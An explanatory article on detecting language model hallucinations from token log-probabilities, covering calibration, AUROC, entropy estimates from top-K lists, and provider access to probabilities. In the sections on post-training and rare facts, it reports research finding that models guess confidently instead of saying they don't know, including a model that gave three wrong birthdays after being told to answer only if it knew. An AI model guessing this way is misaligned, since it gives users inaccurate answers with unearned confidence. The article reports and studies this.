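# Detecting hallucinations from token probabilities and calibrating confidence with conformal prediction

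## What can be seen without access to the model's internals

Hallucination detection is the task of finding language model outputs that are false or unsupported by the source the model should have followed. A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. It does this at every step of an answer, and researchers try to use the probabilities to judge how far to trust the result. The companies that run the most capable models don't disclose their inner workings, but some return the probability of each piece of the answer with the answer. A user can compute an uncertainty score from these probabilities, which is higher where a hallucination seems more likely. Conformal prediction, a general statistical method, can then use a sample of answers already known to be correct or incorrect to turn the score into a decision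 rule with a stated error rate.

### From tokens to probabilities

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often with a hundred thousand entries or more. Given a question, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A sampling procedure picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats on the longer text until the procedure picks a token that marks the end.

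Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that compares hallucination detectors, write the probability of a whole answer as a product. For a question Q and an answer A made of the tokens a₁ to aₙ:

P(A | Q) = P(a₁ | Q) × P(a₂ | Q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | Q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on all the text before that token. If an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36. This is the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the answer is true.

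Such products shrink towards zero over hundreds of tokens, so software works with log-probabilities instead. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, so adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. The three tokens above have log-probabilities of about −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, which sum to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36. A log-probability of 0 corresponds to a probability of 1, and −4.6 to about 0.01.

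Users can often adjust the randomness of the sampling through a setting called temperature. With zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, the usual formula is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The first has a probability of 67% at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2. Changing the temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. Some software reports probabilities before this rescaling and some after, so a cut-off chosen at one temperature may not work at another.

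### Three levels of access

How much of this a user can see depends on the provider. Li and colleagues sort detectors by the access they need, and the table uses their categories. Hidden states are the intermediate numbers a model computes before its logits, attention maps show how heavily each token draws on earlier ones, and weights are the parameters set during training.

| Access | Text and further samples | Token probabilities | Hidden states, attention maps or weights | Typical sign of a hallucination |
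|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only (black-box) | Yes | No | No | Repeated samples disagree, or the model states low confidence |
| Grey-box | Yes | Yes, usually for the likeliest few | No | The chosen tokens had low probability, or several alternatives competed |
| White-box | Yes | Yes, for the whole vocabulary | Yes | Hidden states resemble those that accompanied earlier errors |

A grey-box interface usually returns top-K probabilities, the probabilities of the K most likely tokens at each step. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the full record as the K candidates with their probabilities, plus the chosen token and its probability. The chosen token needs its own entry because sampling sometimes picks one from outside the top K. For the rest of the vocabulary, the user can see only the total remaining probability.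 The user loses little information if the probabilities of the top twenty tokens add up to 0.98, but if they add up to 0.6, the user cannot tell whether the other 0.4 is spread over a few dozen tokens or many thousands.

Most grey-box scores need only simple arithmetic on the token probabilities of a single response, so they add no delay or cost to generation, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025). A user who sees only the text has to pay for more samples to estimate how likely each answer is. Asking the same question fifty times and counting the answers gives only a rough estimate, at fifty times the price.

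The names for these levels conflict in the literature, so readers who rely on the label can easily misjudge what a method requires. Checking the inputs of its formula is safest. Bouchard and Chauhan call methods that use token probabilities "white-box", although these methods use no hidden states. In *TECP*, a method that combines token entropy with conformal prediction, Xu and Lu (2025) call their measure "logit-free" and their setting black-box. But their formula for entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread, sums over the entire vocabulary at every position and so needs more than any top-20 list can supply. Xu and Lu could compute it because they ran their experiments on open models such as Llama and Qwen. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how much the groups disagree. Li and colleagues classify it as grey-box and Bouchard and Chauhan as black-box,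 with better reason, because it has a version for each.

### Which providers return token probabilities

According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*, users can request the log-probability of each output token and up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though the interface sometimes returns fewer. The limit was 5 in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), so documented access has widened.

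Access to token probabilities has mostly narrowed for the newest models. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI instructs developers to remove the log-probability and temperature settings from every request whose reasoning effort is anything other than "none". Reasoning effort controls how much working a model generates before the visible answer. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI presents as its most intelligent model, and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so they have no supported way to return token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the setting. The instruction implies that these three return log-probabilities when reasoning is off, though OpenAI does not say so explicitly. Developers can also use older models such as GPT-4.1, on which Goldshtein and colleagues tested their detector. OpenAI still listed GPT-4.1 in October 2026 without a shutdown date.

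Google introduced the feature for Gemini models on its cloud platform, Vertex AI, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, with K between 1 and 20. Google Cloud recommends it for analysing a model's confidence in its output. The Gemini 3 models no longer offer it. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt reported that neither model returned log-probabilities and was told that this is intended for all 3.X models. A forum reply is weaker evidence than a reference page, but an earlier thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, supports it. A developer there quotes an error message indicating that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support the feature, which had worked until that day.

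It is less clear whether Gemini 2.5 still returns log-probabilities. One participant in the earlier thread wrote that it had stopped too, but J_Kvt found in a later post that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary noted that Google's newer Interactions interface omits the setting, and the reply again said the omission was intentional.

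The usual explanation for such limits is that detailed probabilities make a model easier to copy, because a competitor can train another model on them or even work out part of its weights. Because of the limits, customers of these two companies at the end of 2026 can use grey-box detection mostly on older models, or on newer ones with reasoning switched off. Anyone running an open-weight model, whose developers publish the weights for download, can read the whole distribution at every step. Many studies of grey-box detectors use open-weight models for this reason, even when the detectors are intended for commercial services.

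### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination can mean either a false statement about the world or a statement without support in a source that the model was supposed to follow, such as an article to summarise or a set of retrieved documents. A statement can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. Suppose a model summarises a news report that a fire destroyed 40 houses, but writes 50. The summary is unsupported, even if a later count proves 50 right. A summary that repeats 40 is faithful to the report, but false if the reporter got the number wrong.

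Studies differ in which sense of "hallucination" they use. Bouchard and Chauhan count any nonfactual content as hallucination. Goldshtein and colleagues use the word broadly, for factual errors, mistakes in reasoning and inconsistencies, and only one of their three test sets supplies a source. Li and colleagues cover trivia questions, summaries, mathematics and computer code in a single benchmark. An average over such a collection mixes the two senses, and a detector that does well on one may do badly on the other.

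To test a detector, researchers also need to know which answers were wrong. For short questions, they start from a reference answer. Requiring an exact match is too strict, since it would mark "NYC" as wrong when the reference is "New York City". Xu and Lu instead use a small model that rates the similarity of two texts, and accept an answer that scores above 0.7. Li and colleagues have a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, read the task, the reference answers and the response, then label the response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. They discard the abstentions, so a model's refusals don't affect a detector's result. The judge model also makes mistakes, which affect every result based on its labels.

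Most studies label each response as a whole, so a biography with one false sentence among twenty counts as a hallucination, just as an entirely invented one does. Labeling individual sentences or claims would be more informative, but Li and colleagues decided against it because such units are hard to define consistently across summaries, proofs and code.

### Ranking and calibration

The most common measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of hallucinations the detector catches against the share of correct answers it wrongly flags, as the flagging threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every hallucination above every correct answer gives 1.

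Suppose three hallucinations have uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two correct answers have scores of 0.5 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a hallucination with a correct answer. The hallucination has the higher score in five of them, all except 0.3 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Only the order of the scores enters this calculation. Calibration concerns their size: a stated probability is calibrated if it matches how often such statements prove right, so that of all answers given with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts n answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers nₖ that it holds:

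ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |share correctₖ − average confidenceₖ|

A score can be perfect on one of these measures and bad on the other. In each row of the following table, a model has given ten answers, five correct and five false, and the bins are narrow enough that different confidences fall into different bins.

| Confidence in the five correct answers | Confidence in the five false answers | AUROC | ECE |
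|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first row, every false answer has a lower confidence than every correct one, so a threshold of 0.97 separates them without error. These confidences are still badly wrong as probabilities, since answers with a stated 95% chance of being correct are never correct. The second row is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the false answers. The ECE also depends somewhat on the choice of bins. With a single bin from 0.9 to 1, the first row's ECE would be 0.47.

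Many grey-box scores are not on a probability scale. Bouchard and Chauhan note that the average negative log-probability of an answer has no upper limit, and that it is more useful for ranking answers than for interpreting any single one. But given labelled answers, one can rescale such a score to match the observed frequencies, or use conformal prediction to set a threshold on it directly. Neither method changes the order of the answers, so neither can improve a score that ranks them badly.

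Pooling many questions can also make a ranking look better than it is. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of uncertainty methods (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), reports a finding by Taubenfeld and colleagues that methods with good overall calibration often struggle to tell right from wrong answers to the same question. For example, a model might answer an easy question ten times and get it right eight times, then answer a hard one ten times and get it right twice. A score that assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every answer to the easy question and 0.2 to every answer to the hard one has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.80 over the twenty answers. Within either question, however, it ranks answers no better than chance, so it would not help a user pick the best of the ten answers to the hard question.

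## Why token probability says something about truth, and when it does not

A language model learns to predict text, and the task itself makes no reference to truth. The case for judging truth from its probabilities rests on three claims:

1. Training makes a model's token probabilities match how often those tokens follow in real text.
2. If many texts agree on a fact, the model concentrates its probability on one answer.
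3. Errors are therefore more common where the model spreads its probability over several answers.

All three hold fairly well when a model trained only to predict text answers a short factual question. They hold less well once developers turn the model into an assistant, and they don't cover some kinds of error at all.

### How training ties probability to text

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using examples of good answers and then, usually, reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others.

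Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the tokens that really came next. Suppose a sentence opening occurs 100 times in the training text, followed by "Paris" 90 times and "Lyon" 10 times. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of q and "Lyon" the rest, its average loss is:

−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.33, when q is 0.9, the true frequency. Too little confidence raises it to 0.69 at q = 0.5, and too much raises it to 0.47 at q = 0.99.

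Most openings occur only once, so a model cannot learn these frequencies by counting. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why the match should still extend to new questions and whole answers. They sample 50 answers to a question, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If the model is semantically calibrated, its most common answer is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

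Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. It could then have lowered its loss by moving some probability away from its most probable answer whenever its confidence was 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such correction would lower the loss. They assume that pretraining finds all the easy corrections, and have only partial theoretical support for this. The model must also be able to make the correction from the first token on, so it needs some estimate of how its own answers will be distributed before it has written any of them, but it does not need to identify the correct one.

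To test this, they ran more than 650 experiments with models of half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Among these models, accuracy had no visible relation to calibration error, because a weak base model makes more mistakes but is also less confident. This is good evidence for the link between probability and truth in base models, though it concerns groups of answers with the same meaning, not single wordings.

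### What post-training changes

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known measurement of how post-training affects calibration. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge, the expected calibration error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training, about ten times as large. An average gap of about seven percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still small enough for many uses, but multiple choice is an easy case because a single token (A, B, C or D) represents the whole answer.

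Other models had much larger gaps between probability and accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested models on practice material for the United States medical licensing examination. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, the answer was right 93% of the time. For its predecessor, GPT-3.5, such answers were right 55% of the time. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale. Scale is less likely to be the full explanation, because later results showed that even very small base models were well calibrated. Differences in post-training could also account for the gap.

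Nakkiran and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version that also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Fine-tuning on examples uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, whereas DPO trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The first two versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was badly miscalibrated. This comparison covers only one family of models, but many post-trained models in the larger set of experiments were also miscalibrated, typically through overconfidence.

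*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using the base model as a reference for correcting its post-trained version. This suits open-weight models whose developers publish both versions, but customers of a commercial service rarely have access to the base model.

Rewarding a model for correct answers can damage its calibration. Suppose a model's evidence supports three answers with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and training gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. A model that samples answers in those proportions scores 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345 points on average, while one that always gives the first answer scores 0.40. Training therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 1, even though that answer has only a 0.40 chance of being correct.

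This matters more for detection than a uniform rise in confidence would. If post-training raised every confidence without changing the order of the answers, rescaling would correct it. But if it pushes the confidence of both a well-supported answer and a weak guess close to 1, the two become hard to tell apart by confidence. Real post-training is much less extreme, so only part of the difference is lost, and how much varies by model.

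### Why rare facts lead to errors

The argument holds for well-known facts. Thousands of documents give Einstein's date of birth, and models seldom get it wrong. Models are less reliable on the birthday of someone whose only public record is an obituary, and for such facts a mathematical result links calibration to error.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts that no one could infer from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assume ideal conditions, in which all the training text is true and each document contains at most one such fact. They call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text, so the comparison is with text rather than an answer key.

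The proof starts from the facts that the training text misses. The Good-Turing estimate gives the probability that the next fact drawn from the same source will be new as the number of facts that appeared exactly once, divided by the total number n of observations. This is because, if we set aside one of the n observations at random, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when it occurred only once.

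Suppose the estimate is 20%. A calibrated model must then give unseen statements, taken together, about 20% of its probability. If it gave them nothing, it would repeat the facts in its training text more often than real text does, and so would be miscalibrated. But the training text contains nothing that distinguishes an unseen truth from an unseen falsehood, and the possible falsehoods far outnumber the truths. Almost all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements. Kalai and Vempala show that, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text:

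hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and there are many ways to get that kind of fact wrong. The bound also requires that no unseen statement be much more likely to be true than the others.

The number of facts a model has seen once matters in this result because it indicates how many facts of the same kind the model has never seen. The result does not imply that the model gets the once-seen facts wrong, and it may well remember them. The theorem also gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. Nor does it apply to summaries that contradict their source, since a system could check these against the source and remove the mistakes.

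Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They relate generating true statements to the simpler task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from real text and the other half are random falsehoods. The model serves as the classifier: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. With V for the number of valid statements, and leaving prompts aside:

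error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − V/E − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and their total probability in real text. It is small for a calibrated model.

The classifier can fail in two ways, and each implies errors by the model:

- **It accepts falsehoods.** Each of these has a probability above 1/E in the model, so the model generates them at least as often as a random draw from all falsehoods would.
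- **It rejects true statements.** Suppose these make up 10% of real text. A calibrated model must give about 10% of its probability to the statements below the threshold. True statements can account for at most V/E of that, because each has a probability of at most 1/E. False statements make up the rest.

The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each form half of the test.

A question about a person's birthday has one correct answer and 364 incorrect ones. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated learner can come close to this minimum error rate. A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration. For example, a model that looks up the answers to a fixed list of questions and replies "I don't know" to all others never hallucinates.

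The theorem is encouraging for detection because the errors that calibration makes unavoidable are easy to spot from token probabilities. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday gives each date a probability of about 1/365, a log-probability of −5.9. Detection then depends on post-training leaving this spread of probability intact. Some of it clearly remained when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times. They told it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

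They argue that such guesses persist because of how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess can only help the score, so training for these tests encourages guessing. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t.

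### Repeated falsehoods and questions with several answers

Both theorems assume that the training text contains no falsehoods. Real training text contains many, and a model that matches it reproduces them. For example, the colour red does not enrage bulls, since they cannot see it as people do. Suppose that 80% of the training passages on the subject contain the false claim that it does, and the other 20% contain the correct answer. A base model that has learned these frequencies gives the false answer a probability of 0.8 and the true one 0.2. Any score that treats high probability as a sign of truth will then favour the false answer. Sampling the model again does not help, because most samples will repeat the mistake.

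Here the model fails because its probabilities match the text. This failure is consistent with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues measured, because they averaged over questions on which written sources are mostly right, and a small group of confident misconceptions barely changes such an average. Kalai and colleagues note that several studies found that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training therefore removes some of the errors that calibration measurements cannot detect, even though it harms calibration.

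A correct answer can also have a low probability. Asked to name a prime number below 20, a model can choose among eight correct answers. If it divides its probability evenly among them, each has a probability of 0.125 and a log-probability of −2.08. The misconception about bulls has a log-probability of −0.22, so a detector that relies on log-probability would rate the correct prime as more likely to be a hallucination than the false claim.

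Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric if it lies in the data or the question itself. More training data could reduce only the epistemic kind. Token probabilities combine the two, and a list of the top 20 tokens does not separate them. Differences in wording also split probability between answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Grouping answers by meaning removes this effect, but the eight primes would still form eight groups.

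### Errors made with high certainty

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases in three steps.

The researchers first selected trivia questions that the model knew, by which they meant that it answered correctly every time, once when picking the most likely token at each step and five times with random sampling. They then put the same questions into two new prompts. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students prepare for a test, and the text contains a few deliberate spelling mistakes. The model now answered some of the questions incorrectly. The researchers measured its certainty in these answers in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.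 For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were above the threshold, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. The models came from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families and had 7 to 27 billion parameters. In the base version of Mistral, with the child prompt, about 20% of the hallucinations had a first-token probability above 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more, so a threshold chosen for the base model would miss more hallucinations in the instruction-tuned version.

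These high-certainty hallucinations recurred across prompts more often than chance would explain. When the instruction-tuned Mistral model answered one trivia set under two prompts, 36% of the high-certainty hallucinations found under either prompt occurred under both. Random subsets of its hallucinations of the same size overlapped by only 8%.

The percentages are shares of the hallucinations on questions that the model could answer, under prompts that the researchers chose because they provoke errors. These figures do not measure the share of confident errors in ordinary use. In the Alice and Bob prompt, guessing is better than leaving a blank, and Bob only needs to pass. A model that continues this dialogue with a wrong answer may be accurately predicting what a mediocre student would say. But the child prompt, which has no such feature, also produced confident errors. Even in the worst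 setting, most of the hallucinations were below the threshold, so low probability remained a useful warning sign.

In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested their notion of knowledge by altering the models' hidden states during generation in a way meant to make answers more factual. This removed up to 22% of the errors on questions the models had shown they could answer, but less than 8% of the errors on questions they had consistently failed. Confident errors despite knowledge made up 9% to 43% in this study, much as before.

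Ruscio and Thompson (2026) suggest a possible mechanism in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a study of open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In a substantial fraction of failures, they could read the first token of the correct answer from the model's intermediate layers, although another token had the highest final logit. A common token may start with an advantage that the correct one fails to overcome. For most of the models, raising the correct token's support to its usual level in successful answers put it first in most failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, which is a reason to be careful about saying that the model "knew" the correct ones.

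A grey-box user sees only the resulting token probabilities. If the correct token's logit is slightly lower than the chosen token's, the correct token appears near the top of the list of alternatives, and the spread of probability is a warning sign. If its logit is lower by 5, the chosen token is about 150 times as likely, and the probabilities look much like those for a well-known fact.

### Reasoning before the answer

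The explanation of semantic calibration requires a model to be able to estimate the distribution of its own answers. A model cannot easily do this for a hard problem before working through it, so the argument is weaker for the many current models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this requirement by training small add-ons to base models to predict, from a mathematics question alone, how the model's final answers would be distributed. Where the add-on predicted this well, the model was also well calibrated.

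When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. On a set of grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy. Post-trained models were also underconfident on these problems but overconfident on a harder set, so a correction learned on one set would worsen calibration on the other. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration from reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, but it does not rule it out.

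The final answer's token probabilities are even less informative, because the answer comes after the working. Once the working ends with "so the total is 42", the model will give "42" a probability close to 1 when it restates the answer, even if the working contains a mistake. Any sign of uncertainty is more likely to appear in the intermediate steps, which commercial services often hide.

Reasoning prevents some errors, but having fewer errors does not make the remaining ones easier to detect. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

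### Which errors leave a trace

Token probabilities reveal an error when its cause also spreads probability across several answers. This usually happens when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and also when it gives a right and a wrong answer similar probabilities. Token probabilities do not reveal the error when the model gives a wrong answer high probability, either because a misconception dominates the training text or because post-training rewarded the guess.

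The second group limits how well any detector based on these probabilities can do. Suppose that a share c of a model's hallucinations have token probabilities just like those of correct answers, and that a detector separates all the others perfectly. It ranks the indistinguishable ones no better than chance, so its AUROC is:

(1 − c) × 1 + c × 0.5 = 1 − c/2

If c is 0.3, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.85, whatever formula the detector applies to the probabilities. Catching the remaining errors requires other evidence, such as a reliable document to check the answer against.

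## Scores computed from the probabilities of a single answer

A detector has to combine the probabilities of every token in an answer into one uncertainty score. The common formulas combine them differently, and each works best for a particular kind of error. Some errors slightly lower the probabilities throughout an answer, while others affect a single token. The formulas need no labelled examples, unlike detectors trained on the same probabilities.

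Below, pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the t-th token of the answer, and n is the number of tokens.

### Total and average log-probability

The simplest score is the total log-probability of the answer:

L = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ

The negative of this sum, −L, is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which rises as the answer becomes less probable.

The total probability suits short answers, where any wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. It works less well when answers differ in length, because no probability exceeds 1 and an extra token can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. A hundred-token answer with a probability of 0.99 at every token has a total of 0.37, lower than the 0.5 of a one-token guess at that probability. Bouchard and Chauhan point out that the total penalises a long answer relative to a shorter one with the same meaning.

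The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the total by the number of tokens to give the average log-probability, L/n. Researchers often report it in one of two other forms:

geometric mean = exp(L/n)

perplexity = exp(−L/n)

The geometric mean lies between 0 and 1. Perplexity is its reciprocal, so a perplexity of 4 corresponds to a typical token probability of one in four. All three forms rank answers by risk in the same order, so they have the same AUROC.

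The average suits errors that affect the whole answer, such as a translation that has nothing to do with its source, but it can hide an error in a single token. Suppose a user asks for a year, and the model replies with one token, which has probability 0.3. The geometric mean is also 0.3. If the model instead gives the year in a sentence with nine other tokens, each at 0.99, the geometric mean rises to 0.88, although the year is just as doubtful. The total probability only falls from 0.30 to 0.27.

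### The least likely token

A third score uses only the smallest token probability in the answer, min pₜ. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses the equivalent largest negative log-probability. This score is well suited to detecting an error in a single name, date or number, because high probabilities elsewhere in the answer don't raise the minimum. But the minimum can also come from an unusual word that isn't an error, and a longer answer is more likely to contain one.

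The three scores can disagree about the same answers:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Total probability | Geometric mean | Perplexity | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four at 0.9, one at 0.3 | 0.197 | 0.72 | 1.38 | 0.3 |
| B | Ten at 0.85 | 0.197 | 0.85 | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| C | Ten at 0.7 | 0.028 | 0.70 | 1.43 | 0.7 |

Answers A and B have nearly identical total probabilities, so a detector that uses the total rates them as equally risky. A scores as riskier than B on both the geometric mean and the minimum. C scores as riskier than A on the total and the geometric mean, but less risky on the minimum.

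Which of them is right depends on what the 0.3 token in answer A is. If it is part of a date, the model may well have guessed the date. If it is "roughly" where the model could equally have written "about", its low probability has no bearing on whether the answer is true. The formulas cannot distinguish these cases because their only inputs are probabilities.

### Entropy and the margin between the top two

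The scores so far use only the probability of the chosen token. Two others also use the alternatives at each position. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v)

Here pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, about 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, if every token is equally likely. The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens:

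mₜ = pₜ(likeliest) − pₜ(second likeliest)

A detector can average the entropy or the margin over the answer, or use only the highest entropy or the smallest margin. Entropy works well for detecting errors that happen when the model has many candidates and no good one, and the margin for errors that happen when a right and a wrong candidate are nearly tied.

Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 at two different positions. At the first, one other token has the remaining 0.5, so the entropy is 0.69 and the margin is 0. At the second, fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, so the entropy is 2.65 and the margin is 0.49. The log-probability of the chosen token is the same at both positions, but the first is more worrying by margin and the second by entropy.

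Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026), in *LogitScope*, a software tool for inspecting token probabilities, add a measure called varentropy, the variance of the negative log-probabilities at a position:

varentropy = Σᵥ pₜ(v) (ln pₜ(v))² − Hₜ²

They interpret high entropy with high varentropy as a sign of several distinct competing alternatives. The formula only partly supports this, since an even tie between two tokens has a varentropy of exactly 0. Varentropy is high when there is one leading token and many unlikely ones, as at the second position above, where it is 3.8.

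All these measures depend strongly on the form of a text. Ahmed and colleagues ran the preamble of the United States Declaration of Independence through a small language model, first in its normal order and then with the words reversed. Reversing the words raised the average entropy from 1.70 to 6.33 and the perplexity from about 12 to 1,834. Even in ordinary text, a sentence could often begin with many different words, so the entropy of its first word is weak evidence about whether the facts that follow are correct.

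### Estimating entropy from a top-K list

Entropy is a sum over the whole vocabulary, but a grey-box user has only the top-K probabilities. Suppose K is 5 and the visible probabilities are 0.40, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. They add up to 0.60, which leaves 0.40 for the invisible tail. The table compares three simple estimates of the entropy with the possible true values for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

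| Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Ignore the tail | 0.93 |
| Rescale the five visible probabilities to add up to 1 | 1.04 |
| Treat the tail as one extra token | 1.30 |
| True value if the tail is as narrow as possible | 2.49 |
| True value if the tail is spread evenly | 5.90 |

No token in the tail can be more likely than the fifth token on the list, which has probability 0.02, so the tail must contain at least twenty tokens. That minimum gives the lower of the two true values, and all three estimates are well below it. In general, these estimates can be too low but never too high.

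The size of this error varies with the tail, so it can reverse the ranking of two positions. For example, suppose a thousand tokens have a probability of 0.001 each at one position, while at another the leading token has 0.99 and four others share the remaining 0.01. The true entropies are 6.91 and 0.07. If a user with a top-5 list ignores the tail, the estimates are 0.03 and 0.07, so the model wrongly appears more certain at the first position. Treating the tail as one token gives 0.04 and 0.07, which is still the wrong order.

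Rescaling puts this pair in the right order, with 1.61 and 0.07. But 1.61 is the highest value it can give for five tokens, and it gives the same value when the probability is split evenly between only five candidates. It therefore helps to record the missing probability alongside the estimate. In the example, the missing probability is 0.995 at the first position and 0 at the second. A list of twenty tokens usually leaves a much smaller tail than a list of five. The log-probability of the chosen token and the margin avoid the problem because they can be computed without the tail.

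### Average log-probability in machine translation

Some of the earliest good evidence for these scores came from translation systems much smaller than current language models. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) trained a German-to-English system on two thirds of a public dataset of 5.8 million sentence pairs, then used it to translate about 1.3 million clean sentences from the remaining third.

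Hallucinations were too rare to find by reading translations at random, so for each detection method the researchers took the 250 translations with the worst scores and 250 more from roughly the worst 0.4%. Professional translators labelled the resulting 3,415 translations. They judged 60% of them correct and found 294 hallucinations, which here means translations detached from their source. In one, the system translated a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm as a sentence about a hotel near the train station.

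The average log-probability was the best hallucination detector that did not need a human translation for comparison. It performed about as well as COMET, a quality measure that does need one. A version of COMET that does not need a human translation found fewer than half as many hallucinations, although it was good at finding ordinary translation errors.

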